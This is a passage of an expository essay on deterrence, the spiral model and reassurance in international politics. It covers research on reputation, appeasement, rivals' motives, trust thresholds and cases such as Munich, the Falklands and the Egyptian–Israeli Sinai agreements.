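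If Press is right, Munich is weak evidence that concessions do harm by changing a rival's beliefs, but it may still be good evidence that they do harm by handing over resources. The concessions helped shift the balance of power toward Germany, which got the Czech border fortifications in 1938. When Germany occupied the rest of the country, it also got the Škoda arms works and the Czech army's equipment, including tanks that it used against Poland and France.

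According to Jervis, Hitler did expect Britain and France to fight in September 1939, but doubted that they would keep fighting once Poland had fallen. He thought Britain had enough in common with Germany to make peace after limited fighting. A promise to declare war could not have deterred him, even if he believed it. Britain would have had to convince him that it would keep fighting after early defeats, as Winston Churchill tried to tell a German diplomat in 1938. Jervis also believed that Hitler would have fought in any case. If so, firmness at Munich might have brought war on better terms for the Allies but would not have prevented it.

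### Does backing down earn a reputation?

Hitler was an unusual ruler, so he is a poor test of a claim about rivals in general. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics* (1996), studied a series of crises before the First World War to see whether deterrence theory or social psychology better explained how reputations form. He concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. He argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character, and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. A government therefore attributes an adversary's retreat to the situation and does not count on another, but it sees firmness as part of the adversary's character. As a result, a state can become known among its enemies as tough, but not as weak.

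Press tested the matter again in his doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), using American and British archives on the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats in those years and then backed down, yet its credibility with Western leaders grew. If governments judged one another by past behaviour, those leaders should have taken each new threat less seriously. American and British officials worried constantly about their own reputations but did not use the Soviet Union's to assess its threats. However, Press studied a challenger that did not carry out its threats, and a defender that makes concessions may leave a different impression.

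Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that such studies are based on the wrong stage of a dispute. Once a crisis is under way, leaders have absorbed an opponent's past conduct into their view of what it cares about, so they talk mostly about what is new, such as troop movements or the latest diplomatic note. A retreat should have its greatest effect earlier, when another government is deciding whether to start a crisis.

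Their example is the Argentine invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that since the Suez crisis of 1956 Britain had always made a deal over colonial questions instead of using force, most recently over Rhodesia. The junta invaded, confident that Britain would not respond forcefully, but Britain sent a task force and retook the islands. Argentine officials discussed Britain's record only before the invasion, so a historian who read only the papers from the crisis itself would have found no direct evidence that the record mattered.

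To test the idea more widely, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to open fighting. A country received a bad-reputation score of 1 in the year after it yielded in a dispute without using force, and the score fell by 0.1 each year until it reached 0. They compared how often other states started disputes with countries that had different scores, controlling for relative power, distance, alliances, democracy and each country's number of recent disputes.

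| Country's record | How likely a new challenge is |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not having yielded for ten years | More than twice as likely |
| The same, leaving out challenges from the state it yielded to | About 60 per cent more likely |
| Yielded last year in a territorial dispute (new territorial challenges only) | More than fifteen times as likely |
| No military victory for ten years, compared with one last year | 50 per cent more likely |

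These results count against the view that past retreats have no consequences, but also against the strong version of Schelling's argument. Yielding in a dispute over something other than territory had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on new territorial challenges. The benefit of a past victory is also fragile, because it appears only when the analysis controls for how many disputes a country has been in.

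In the data, challenges tend to follow retreats, but there are several possible reasons. A country that gives way over a border may face another challenge because its neighbour now thinks it irresolute, because the dispute is still unresolved, or because losing territory made it weaker. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that the pattern held when they controlled for lasting differences between pairs of countries, but a worsening quarrel could still explain it. The figure for bystanders is the best evidence that beliefs are involved, because bystanders gained nothing from the concession. Even when doubled, the risk of a challenge is usually low, since most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years.

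A critic who replied to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks granted that a state's record probably influences its potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to coerce another. This position is close to what the figures on territory suggest. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in the same magazine, pointed to similar patterns elsewhere. For example, governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than governments that hold firm.

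Governments behave as though yielding is harmful. Suppose a state loses 1 unit by yielding to a demand and 3 by fighting. If it expects only one demand, it should yield. If it expects yielding to bring three more demands of the same size, it would lose 4 units by yielding to them all, so it should fight over the first. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, tested this logic on more than 200 coercive threats and found that states gave way more readily when they did not expect further challenges.

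Sechser's earlier *Goliath's Curse* (2010) uses the same fear to explain why powerful states so often fail to coerce weak ones. A weak state that appeases a powerful one loses reputation as well as what it concedes. The powerful state could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that its strength contributes to information problems that get in the way. This work shows that governments fear further demands, but not how often concessions lead to them. Nor does Sechser think firmness automatically helps. The University of Virginia, where he teaches, reports his finding that carrying out threats seems to bring few benefits to a state's reputation and considerable drawbacks.

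The argument has since moved from whether reputations matter to when they do. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2021) see recent books as a step towards agreement that reputation is important, but complain that researchers still know little about the psychology of the people who judge it. Researchers also disagree about whether a reputation belongs to the state or to its leader. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a bad reputation outlasted the leader who earned it, whereas Danielle Lupton argues in *Reputation for Resolve* that leaders build reputations of their own.

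### Challengers who act from need

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who studied many failures of deterrence, raise a different objection. The deterrence model assumes that challengers look for opportunities and attack wherever a commitment looks weak. Lebow and Stein found that leaders often challenged commitments that looked strong and left weak ones alone. Many of these leaders were afraid of losing something, such as power at home or a weakening strategic position. Egypt attacked a militarily stronger Israel in 1973 because the Egyptian government could not tolerate the continued occupation of the Sinai.

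In the worked example, doing nothing was worth 0 to the challenger. Suppose it is worth −1, because the leader expects a coup if nothing changes. A challenge is then better whenever 1 − 4*q* is greater than −1, which is when the chance of resistance is below 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, this leader attacks although a secure leader would not. If doing nothing is worth −4, the leader attacks even when certain that the defender will fight. A threat can therefore provoke the attack it was meant to prevent if it worsens the leader's present position, as the American oil embargo worsened Japan's in 1941.

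Lebow and Stein add that leaders who feel they have no choice tend to persuade themselves that they will succeed, so they discount even clear warnings. Such leaders may also resist a threat because they think complying would look weak and invite new demands. The target of a threat can thus believe in the deterrence model too, which is one reason threats often need to come with a believable assurance that compliance will end the matter.

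A government that worries about its credibility can also talk itself into defending things it does not need. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration committed itself to Quemoy and Matsu, small islands controlled by the Nationalist government on Taiwan but close to the Chinese coast. Senior officials who had doubted the islands' importance came to see them as vital to Asia's security. In a classified statement, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that losing them would probably endanger friendly governments as far away as Japan and Thailand.

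Defenders of deterrence usually reply that Lebow and Stein chose cases in which deterrence had already failed. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal made this objection in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989). Suppose that 100 governments are tempted to attack a neighbour, and that threats stop all but ten of them. As in the studies of arms races that began with disputes, the successes drop out of the record, leaving only the ten failures. These ten governments were also the hardest to deter, so an unusual number of them will have desperate or deluded leaders.

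This is a good reply to any claim about how often deterrence fails. It doesn't show that deterrence often works, because a government that never attacked may never have wanted to. It also doesn't refute the evidence that some leaders acted from need, and firmness is most dangerous against those leaders.

Both explanations can be right about the same war. Most scholars of the Falklands War agree that the Argentine junta wanted to distract attention from its troubles at home, the kind of motive Lebow and Stein describe. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept this but think the junta would probably not have invaded if it had judged British resolve correctly.

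### When appeasement has worked

Munich gave appeasement such a bad name that for decades few scholars asked whether it ever succeeds. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, define it broadly as sustained, one-sided concessions meant to avoid war, at least in the short term. A government might make them to resolve a rival's grievances for good, to quiet a lesser enemy and concentrate on a greater one, or to gain time to rearm and find allies. Whether the policy succeeds depends on which of these goals the government had.

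Ripsman and Levy argue that Britain made concessions in the 1930s mainly to gain time. They say British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. These leaders thought that the balance of power had shifted towards Germany by the Rhineland crisis of 1936, and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. If so, Hitler's later demands do not prove that the policy failed, since British leaders expected further demands.

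This reading is contested, and the following year the journal that published it carried an exchange between Ripsman and Levy and three of their critics, *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s* (2009). The reading is also hard to reconcile with some of what Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain wrote at the time. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, he told his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word. In any case, buying time is risky because the rival may use it better. Britain had more modern fighters and a working radar network by 1940, but Germany had been arming as well.

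The case for conceding to a lesser enemy is stronger. Daniel Treisman, in *Rational Appeasement* (2004), accepts that a state may want to look tough to future challengers, but points out that fighting uses up resources it may need against them. A state with the resources for only one war that faces two challengers may gain a fearsome reputation from the first war and have nothing left for the second. It may do better to give way on the smaller issue and keep its forces for the larger one.

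British policy towards the United States around 1900 fits this description. Britain accepted arbitration of Venezuela's border with British Guiana after American threats in 1895. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of a canal across Central America, and in 1903 the British member of a tribunal sided with the United States against Canada over the Alaskan boundary. Britain was then free to concentrate its fleet against Germany, and the United States became a friend. Stephen Rock treats this as a success in *Appeasement in International Politics* (2000) and argues that concessions can satisfy an adversary whose aims are limited. The United States was very strong, so the case is also an exception to Van Evera's warning about appeasing strong states. But for several years one American demand followed another, much as the deterrence model predicts, and a British minister in 1901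 could not have been sure they would stop.

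## The view that policy should depend on the rival's motives

British concessions helped make a friend of the United States around 1900, but concessions to Germany in 1938 did not prevent a war. An obvious explanation is that the two rivals wanted different things. Building on this idea, the American political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd argue that the spiral and deterrence models are both right, but about different rivals, so a government should choose its policy according to what it believes about its rival's motives.

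### Greed and fear

In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) distinguishes whether a rival is greedy from whether it feels insecure, two questions that people often confuse. Greed and insecurity are matters of degree, but treating each as either present or absent gives four kinds of rival.

| | Feels secure | Feels insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Security-seeking** | Little reason for conflict | Spiral model |
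| **Greedy** | Deterrence model | Neither model |

The deterrence model assumes that the rival is greedy and feels safe. Such a rival already knows that the defender means it no harm, so restraint does not reassure it and may make the defender look weak. Glaser points out that deterrence theory in general makes neither assumption. A frightened state that wants only security may still attack to make itself safer, and its neighbours may need to deter it.

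Some historians argue that German leaders wanted expansion and deliberately provoked war in 1914. Glaser argues that this shows only that the war was not an accident, although many readers take it as a refutation of the spiral model. To discredit the model, a historian would also have to show that insecurity did not drive Germany's interest in war.

Glaser considers the insecure greedy state the most important case that the two models overlook. In his 2024 essay he calls it a "mixed" state. Such a state would behave aggressively even if it were certain that its adversary wanted only security, and fear also makes it aggressive.

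The payoffs used so far can show why such a state is hard to manage. Suppose B is greedy and thinks that A might match B's move, always defect, or always cooperate. If B holds back, it earns 1 unless A always defects, in which case it earns −1. If B defects, it earns 2 if A always cooperates and 0 otherwise. So B will hold back only if it thinks A is more likely than not to match its move.

| A's policy | B expects A to match | B expects A to defect anyway | B expects A to cooperate anyway | B's payoff from holding back | B's payoff from defecting |
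|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate forces | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Large build-up | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Large one-sided cuts | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The build-up convinces B that A is hard to exploit, but B defects because it now expects to suffer even if it behaves well. The cuts remove B's fear, but B still defects because A now looks like an easy target.

Glaser suggests that Russia may be a mixed state. In his view, it had designs on Ukraine before NATO moved towards admitting Ukraine, and the prospect of Ukrainian membership then made it insecure as well. If so, the West probably never had a good way to prevent the invasion. Giving up NATO expansion might have delayed it, but a stronger Russia might have invaded later anyway. Admitting Ukraine would have reduced Russian security. NATO instead raised the possibility of membership while leaving Ukraine outside,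 which Glaser thinks may have frightened Russia without deterring it. The mixed-state interpretation is plausible, but the invasion cannot confirm it, because a purely greedy or purely frightened Russia would also have had a reason to invade.

A government may not know whether its rival is greedy or frightened, or it may know that the rival is both. Glaser acknowledges that these two problems can lead to the same policies, including the mixture of threats and promises that Jervis recommended.

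Rival governments also contain people who disagree. Glaser argues that a defender's policy may work mainly by changing who wins those disagreements, and less by teaching any leader something new. If the defender arms, hard-liners can cite this as proof that they were right. Moderates can answer that their own country provoked the build-up, but Glaser doubts that they can sustain this argument for long unless the defender soon shows some restraint in return. In 1992 he considered what the United States should do if hard-liners regained power in Moscow. He thought that switching to competitive policies would probably backfire if Russian institutions were bad at judging foreign threats.

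### Rivals that misjudge themselves

In his MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the two models, Van Evera asks whether the rival is an aggressor and then whether it knows that it is one. An aggressor that knows this will assume that everyone else knows too. It makes demands to find out whether the victim has recognized its aims, so it takes a concession as a sign of weakness. Firmness is safest against such a rival.

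Other aggressors forget each act of aggression as soon as they commit it. Van Evera calls them "neurotic Wilhelmine states", after the Germany of Wilhelm II, and thinks appeasement may be safer with them. According to Glaser, a state might become like this because it justifies expansion as self-defence and ends up believing its own justification, or because it fails to notice that its greed produced the alliances that now frighten it. Britain's agreements with France and Russia after 1904 looked to many Germans like encirclement, although the German fleet had done much to cause them.

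Van Evera treats legitimacy the same way. Much depends on whether the rival believes its own claim is legitimate, even if others don't. If it does, it is less likely to see a concession as a sign of general weakness and more likely to resent a refusal.

These conditions can conflict with the other two on his list, the rival's strength and whether the thing it wants would help it to take more. Glaser reports that Chinese officials regard the use of force to achieve unification with Taiwan as a matter of security and territorial integrity. On Van Evera's account, this sincere belief makes firmness more dangerous. But China is strong, and control of the island would probably improve its military position in the western Pacific, so concessions are also more dangerous. Van Evera does not say how to weigh one condition against another, so his list mainly helps a government identify the questions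 it has to answer.

### How much trust is enough?

Kydd turned the conditional view into a model that gives a definite rule. He defines trust as the probability that a state assigns to the other being security-seeking. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his game with the same payoffs as the tables above. Suppose that a greedy B will defect and that a security-seeking B trusts A enough to cooperate. The chance that B cooperates is then A's trust, *t*, and the rule from the stag hunt applies. A security-seeking A gets 2*t* − (1 − *t*) on average from cooperating and *t* from defecting, so it should cooperate when *t* is at least one half.

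The threshold depends on how much A loses if it is exploited. If A loses *L* instead of 1, it should cooperate when *t* is at least *L*/(1 + *L*). A state that can easily defend itself loses less when a rival cheats, so its threshold is lower. If *L* falls to a quarter, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Glaser has long argued that China and the United States can easily defend their homelands. In his 2024 essay, he notes that the Pacific makes invasion virtually impossible and that both countries can field nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate.

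Smaller stakes also help when a larger decision will follow, because each state can learn something about the other before much is at risk. Halving every payoff does not help by itself, because the gains and losses shrink together and the threshold stays at one half.

Suppose that trust is only 20 per cent on each side and that the two states play two rounds, the first for lower stakes. Each takes cooperation in the first round as proof that the other is security-seeking, and defection as proof that it is greedy. The table shows the total a state can expect over both rounds against a rival that cooperates in the first round only if it is security-seeking.

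| First-round stakes, as a share of the second | Security-seeking state cooperates at first | Security-seeking state defects at first | Greedy state cooperates at first | Greedy state defects at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

At 20 per cent, a greedy state would cooperate in the first round in order to cheat in the second, so its cooperation would not reveal its motives. At 100 per cent, even a security-seeking state would be too afraid to cooperate. At 50 per cent, a security-seeking state cooperates and a greedy one defects, so each side learns which type the other is. Two security-seeking states can then cooperate in the second round, even though each first thought the other was probably greedy.

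Kydd proved that a suitable level of first-round stakes exists however low trust is. The less the states trust each other, the smaller the first step has to be and the narrower the range of suitable stakes. With these payoffs, the range runs from 40 to about 67 per cent when trust is 20 per cent, but only from 20 to 25 per cent when trust is 10 per cent. Real governments cannot measure stakes so finely. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory experiments, people also cooperated less often than the model predicts.

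### The argument for assuming the worst

Realists think that states compete because no higher authority can protect them from one another. Offensive realists conclude that a prudent state should seek as much power as it safely can. Defensive realists such as Glaser think that restraint is often safer. The two schools disagree about whether a government can ever be confident enough in its estimate of the rival's motives to act on it.

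In a 2015 policy brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, Sebastian Rosato argues against relying on estimates of a rival's motives. Only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. An aggressor has reason to look peaceful so that its victims relax, and a peaceful state may want to look aggressive so that predators leave it alone. Even a correct reading of a rival may not stay correct, because new leaders come to power and existing ones change their plans when the balance of power shifts.

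Rosato also denies that a state's goals reveal its intentions. A security-seeking state might plan to make itself safe peacefully or by eliminating its rivals. This is a serious problem for the view that policy should depend on a rival's type. Glaser's distinction between secure and insecure states partly answers it, since a state that feels safe has less reason to eliminate its rivals.

In his review *Realists as Idealists*, Mearsheimer (2011) attacks Glaser's book *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) on different grounds. The book describes what rational states should do. According to Copeland (2011), this depends on their motives, on material facts such as power and the ease of defence, and on what they know about each other's motives. Mearsheimer accepts that the world would be much more peaceful if nearly all states followed this advice. But Glaser himself believes that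 great powers have often acted recklessly, so the first states to follow it would be living among reckless states.

Reckless states are harder to deter because they sometimes start wars that a calculating government would avoid. Allies may fail to help in time, either because each leaves the work to the others or because they are reckless too. Mearsheimer therefore thinks the first mover should try to become much stronger than anyone else and take risks to stay that way. He thinks it should also seriously consider preventive war, attacking a rising power before it becomes too strong.

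The offensive realists' case depends on a very large *L*. If being exploited could destroy a state, and we set *L* at 19, the trust threshold is 95 per cent, and almost no government could be that sure a rival is trustworthy.

Defensive realists reply that arming is also risky. The simple rule gives A a payoff of 1 for defecting against a security-seeking rival, which assumes that the rival won't respond. If the rival arms in response, A gets 0, a loss that a government ignores if it always assumes the worst. With this payoff of 0, cooperating is better whenever 2*t* − (1 − *t*) is at least 0, so the threshold for *t* falls from one half to one third.

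The correction matters much less if *L* really is 19, since the threshold then falls only from 95 to about 90 per cent. In such cases, the reply succeeds only if the war that a spiral might cause would also be terrible, as it would be between nuclear powers.

Mearsheimer concedes that a state acting offensively will probably make its reckless neighbours feel more threatened and respond more aggressively. But he expects a strong state to gain on balance, partly because reckless neighbours will find it hard to form an alliance against it. The history of the German fleet is a reason to doubt this, since Britain, France and Russia overcame long-standing quarrels as German power grew.

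Yoder and Haynes also object that offensive realism is inconsistent, because its proponents usually assume that states are rational, and a rational state cannot ignore even weak evidence about its rival. Rosato's reasons for doubt show that a government can never be certain, but they do not show that every estimate of *t* should be close to zero. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, similarly argues that the theory's assumption about uncertain intentions is either untenable or insufficient, depending on how one interprets it. Yoder and Haynes accept that offensive realism may still describe how leaders think, since suspicious people often discount evidence that should reassure them.

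### Showing goodwill and resolve together

A state that accepts the conditional view still has to act before it knows its rival's motives, and the signals suited to the two kinds of rival tend to conflict. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a state trying to reassure a rival wants to show that their goals are compatible. A state bargaining over a disputed issue wants to show the opposite, that it cares enough about the issue to fight, and it may exaggerate its demands to get more of what it wants. Rosato objects that arms cuts may look like a lack of resolve, and a threat that successfully shows resolve may likewise make a state look greedier than it is.

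Yoder argues that resolve is usually easier to show than goodwill. A leader who publicly promises to defend an ally, and means it, loses nothing by promising, because only a leader who breaks the promise is embarrassed. Signals of goodwill often leave even an honest state worse off. A peaceful state that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to third countries as well as to the rival it hoped to reassure. Honest states therefore tend to send weaker signals, which greedy states can copy with little sacrifice.

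A change in relative power widens the difference in credibility between threats and goodwill. A rising state's threats become more believable because it will be better able to carry them out later, while its goodwill becomes less believable because even a greedy state would behave well while it was weak.

Firmness and reassurance do not always conflict, however. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that the threat "stop or I'll shoot" works only with the implied promise not to shoot someone who stops. In the example of the mixed state, combining a threat with such a promise makes B more confident that A will match B's behaviour. Yoder notes that a state has most reason to add the promise when its rival might otherwise attack first, fearing that one demand will lead to others. A state can also be firm on one issue and reassuring on the rest, provided the rival can tell which issue each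 signal is about.

Defensive forces can also both deter and reassure. Fortifications, for example, make an attack less attractive without making the neighbour easier to invade. Even so, they may be weak evidence of a state's motives. Many greedy states will also buy defence if it is cheaper than offence, and if offence is cheaper, choosing defence costs a peaceful state more.

Glaser argues that purely defensive weapons would not reassure China over Taiwan, because they would weaken China's ability to coerce or invade the island and might encourage Taiwan to declare independence. He concludes that the United States can either defend Taiwan or end its commitment to do so, with no options in between. This seems too stark, because the United States could commit to defending the island and also promise not to support a declaration of independence, the kind of pairing Schelling described, though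 China might not believe the promise.

Arms control can reduce a rival's fear without weakening one side alone. Glaser's example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which essentially banned missile defences that might have stopped the other superpower from retaliating after a nuclear attack. Each side kept its deterrent and gave up a way of threatening the other's. The superpowers did not reach a similar agreement on missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. Both deployed them to make themselves safer, which left American land-based missiles more vulnerable. Glaser thinks a ban on them in the 1970s would have made the United States safer.

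Agreements of this kind are hardest to reach where attack has the advantage, because a state then has more to lose if the other cheats. Glaser suggests letting both sides add defensive systems to reduce that risk. Governments have often failed to agree on which weapons are defensive, as they did at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. But Glaser thinks a treaty with adequate inspection can help even then, because each side can be more confident that the other is not about to start a build-up.

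## Forms of reassurance and their record

Besides treaties with inspection, governments have tried other ways to make a rival feel safer, some of which need no treaty. In 1991 Janice Gross Stein, who had studied failures of deterrence with Lebow, described four. A government can restrain itself, work out norms with its rival that limit how they compete, or make a commitment it cannot take back. The two governments can also set up a limited security regime, meaning rules and monitoring that cover one particular danger. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, gives a longer list from Lebow and Stein's joint work that also includes strategies of reciprocity such as tit-for-tat.

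Stein defines "reassurance" broadly, to include any strategy adversaries can use to make threats and force less likely (quoted in Pauly 2025, *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*). The definition covers measures that make misjudging a rival less dangerous as well as those that show good intentions. Governments that thoroughly distrust each other may still accept measures of the first kind, such as inspections.

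Knopf found far less research on whether reassurance works than on deterrence, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. Evan Montgomery examined three cases and judged that reassurance had failed in two. He blamed the difficulty of telling defensive forces from offensive ones, which leaves a state few ways to show goodwill through its choice of weapons. Knopf objects that this explanation overlooks psychological means of reassurance, such as a gesture that makes people reconsider their image of an enemy.

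### Restraint

Restraint addresses the fear of an imminent attack. A government refrains from steps that would alarm its rival, such as calling up reserves or moving tanks to the border. If the rival was preparing to fight only out of fear, it now has less reason to strike first. Restraint is quick and usually reversible, but if the rival has already decided to attack, the government loses time it needed to prepare.

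In the winter of 1986–87, India held a huge military exercise, Brasstacks, in the desert near Pakistan. Pakistan kept its armoured reserves in the field after its own exercises and moved them closer to Indian Punjab. India then sent more troops to the border. In February, officials meeting in New Delhi agreed that neither country would attack and that both would pull back, one sector at a time. *US-China Reassurance* (He 2025) cites the crisis as an example of mutual restraint and says this restraint eased tensions for several months. The agreement was a modest success. It did nothing about Kashmir, over which the two countries had another serious crisis in 1990, but restraint could remove the immediate danger, which came from the mobilisations themselves.

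Israel tried restraint in October 1973 and was attacked anyway. On 5 October, with Egyptian and Syrian armies massed near its lines, Israel asked the American government to tell both countries that Israel did not intend to attack, in case they were preparing for war out of fear. The message also warned that Israel would respond forcefully if they attacked. The next morning the Israeli chief of staff wanted to strike first, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon.

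President Anwar Sadat of Egypt went to war in 1973 to recover the Sinai, which Israel had held since 1967, not because he feared an Israeli offensive. Israeli restraint would have left the Sinai in Israel's hands. Restraint offers little to a rival that objects to the existing situation. Prime Minister Golda Meir chose not to strike first partly because she expected to need American help and thought Israel was less likely to get it if it fired first. The United States did fly in weapons during the war, so her restraint may have been worthwhile even though it did not prevent the attack.

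### Norms of competition

A government that does not expect an attack may still worry about how far its rival will go to win allies and influence. Norms of competition are meant to set limits, but if the two sides understand those limits differently, each may regard the other's ordinary conduct as cheating.

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement at a summit in Moscow in May 1972. They promised to exercise restraint and agreed that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage" at each other's expense were inconsistent with good relations, but they did not specify which efforts counted. American officials hoped to discourage Soviet support for revolutionary movements in Africa and Asia. Soviet leaders valued the agreement largely because it recognised their country as an equal. They also thought that "peaceful coexistence", a phrase in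 its first principle, allowed them to support wars of national liberation.

Each government soon had reason to complain about the other. Soviet leaders knew something about Egypt's preparations in 1973 but did not plainly warn Washington. After the war, the United States worked to exclude the Soviet Union from Middle Eastern diplomacy. In Angola in 1975–76, the Soviet Union armed one side and supported the Cuban troops fighting for it, while the United States secretly backed that side's opponents. By the time Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, the agreement had little influence on either government.

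Vague rules are harmful even if both sides mean well. Suppose a rule is so vague that a state which follows it, as it understands it, still looks like a violator in 30 per cent of disputes. After five disputes, there is an 83 per cent chance that the state will have looked like a violator at least once. If a clearer rule reduced the figure for each dispute to 5 per cent, the chance over five disputes would be 23 per cent.

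Clearer drafting would not have solved everything, because the two governments really were competing in the Third World. Jervis pointed out that their strong shared interest in avoiding nuclear war was not enough to make both of them show restraint. Either side can prevent an all-out war by giving way, so each is tempted to press on and let the other give way.

The superpowers did better with a narrower, unwritten norm. Each tacitly accepted that the other might intervene in the Middle East to save an ally from catastrophic defeat, which gave the winning side's patron a reason to restrain its own ally. In late October 1973, Israeli forces surrounded Egypt's Third Army after a ceasefire, and Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might intervene alone. The United States put its forces on alert to deter him, but it also pressed Israel to stop and let supplies through. The crisis passed, but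 it is hard to tell how much the norm contributed, since the United States used deterrence and reassurance together.

He gives a more specific example from the border between China and India. In 1996 the two countries agreed not to open fire within two kilometres of the line dividing their forces. In June 2020 their soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley with clubs and stones, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died, but neither side used guns. He thinks the rule was crucial in preventing escalation. It did not prevent the fighting, or the warning shots elsewhere on the border that September. But both armies knew what counted as a violation, which had never been clear under the Basic Principles.

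### Irrevocable commitments

A government can address a rival's doubts about its ultimate aims by making an irrevocable commitment, a public act that it cannot undo and that would make little sense if its aims were hostile. By 1977 Egypt and Israel had fought four wars, and many Israelis doubted that any Arab government would ever accept their state. If they were right, any land Israel returned would become a base for the next war. An Egyptian promise of peace could not remove this doubt, because a hostile Egypt would also make one.

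On 9 November 1977, Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that he was willing to speak to the Knesset, Israel's parliament. He flew to Jerusalem ten days later. In his speech he conceded nothing on territory, demanding that Israel withdraw from all the land it had taken in 1967 and accept a Palestinian state. But he gave up Egypt's long refusal to deal openly with Israel, which he could hardly take back. He also reached the Israeli public directly, which made it harder for Prime Minister Menachem Begin to do nothing in return.

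The visit was convincing partly because Sadat risked so much by making it. Stein writes in *The Turning Point* that Sadat's foreign minister resigned in protest and that most of Sadat's principal advisers opposed any accommodation with Israel. The Arab League suspended Egypt when it signed a peace treaty in 1979, and Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981. A leader who wanted only to catch Israel off guard could have found a less risky way to do it. Even so, shortly before Sadat arrived, the Israeli chief of staff suggested publicly that the visit might be a deception.

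By Kydd's rule, a reassuring gesture should require a sacrifice that a greedy state would be unwilling to make, without leaving the sender open to attack. Sadat mainly sacrificed political support. His visit to Jerusalem lost Egypt allies but left its army in place. Few governments can take an equally dramatic step with so little military risk.

Lebow and Stein, in *Preventing War in the Middle East*, call Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem the most striking example of effective reassurance. Before the 1973 war, Sadat had tentatively offered a partial settlement, but Israel's leaders dismissed it because they were confident in their military superiority. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, proposed a partial withdrawal from the Suez Canal, but could not persuade Prime Minister Golda Meir to make concessions when Israel had won the previous war. Stein argues that Israeli leaders learned how little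 their victories had settled only after the heavy casualties of 1973. By 1977, Sadat was therefore sending a much stronger signal to a more receptive government. Comparing the two offers cannot show how much each change mattered, which is a reason to be careful about generalising from the visit.

Sadat also sounded out Israel before he announced anything, through a secret meeting of Egyptian and Israeli envoys in Morocco in September 1977. A leader who gets a discouraging answer in private will probably never make the public gesture, so irrevocable commitments that fail completely are likely to be rare. Critics found the reverse problem in Lebow and Stein's work on deterrence, where the successes are missing from the record.

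Peace between Egypt and Israel did not necessarily make the rest of the region safer. A critic of the later Camp David agreement, writing in War on the Rocks, calls it an example of "front separation" because it ended the war on one front but may have shifted the conflict to the others. Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, six weeks after it finished withdrawing from the Sinai, and might have hesitated if it had still feared a war with Egypt.

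### Limited security regimes

In 1982 Jervis set out four conditions for rivals to form a security regime, in which states restrain themselves because they expect others to do the same. The great powers must prefer a regulated world to one in which each looks after itself, and each must believe that the others share this preference. None can think that expansion is the best way to be safe, and all must regard both war and the unregulated pursuit of security as harmful.

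Jervis thought these conditions were rare, because mistakes about security can be disastrous and governments find it hard to tell how much security they have. His main example was the Concert of Europe, under which the great powers moderated their policies after the Napoleonic Wars. He did not think American–Soviet relations qualified, because the rules the superpowers followed reflected their power and interests and had little independent effect.

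Stein's limited regimes are less demanding because they cover a single danger, such as surprise attack. A state may join one without trusting its rival any more than before. In the stag hunt, a state that would lose 3 by being exploited needs 75 per cent trust before it cooperates. If monitoring gives it an 80 per cent chance of discovering an attack in time to avoid the loss, its expected loss from being exploited falls to 0.6 and the trust it needs falls to about 38 per cent.

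Egypt and Israel signed agreements in January 1974 and September 1975 to separate their forces in the Sinai. Under the 1975 agreement, Israel withdrew from two strategic mountain passes, and United Nations troops patrolled a buffer zone. Each country could keep no more than 8,000 soldiers and 75 tanks in a limited-force area on its side of the zone. American civilians operated sensors near the passes, and the United States photographed the area from the air and gave the results to both governments. Either side would have had to move its forces through ground the other could watch before launching a major attack.

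An earlier arrangement in the Sinai had been much weaker because the United Nations troops stationed there since the Suez crisis could stay only with Egypt's consent. In May 1967 President Gamal Abdel Nasser told them to leave, and war followed within three weeks. The later agreements gave both sides better information, and the United States had a large stake in keeping them going. Conditions had also moved closer to those Jervis required. Stein finds that by 1974 leaders on both sides had learned how much they could lose even by using force successfully. The agreements have a good record, but they helped two governments that already wanted to avoid another war.

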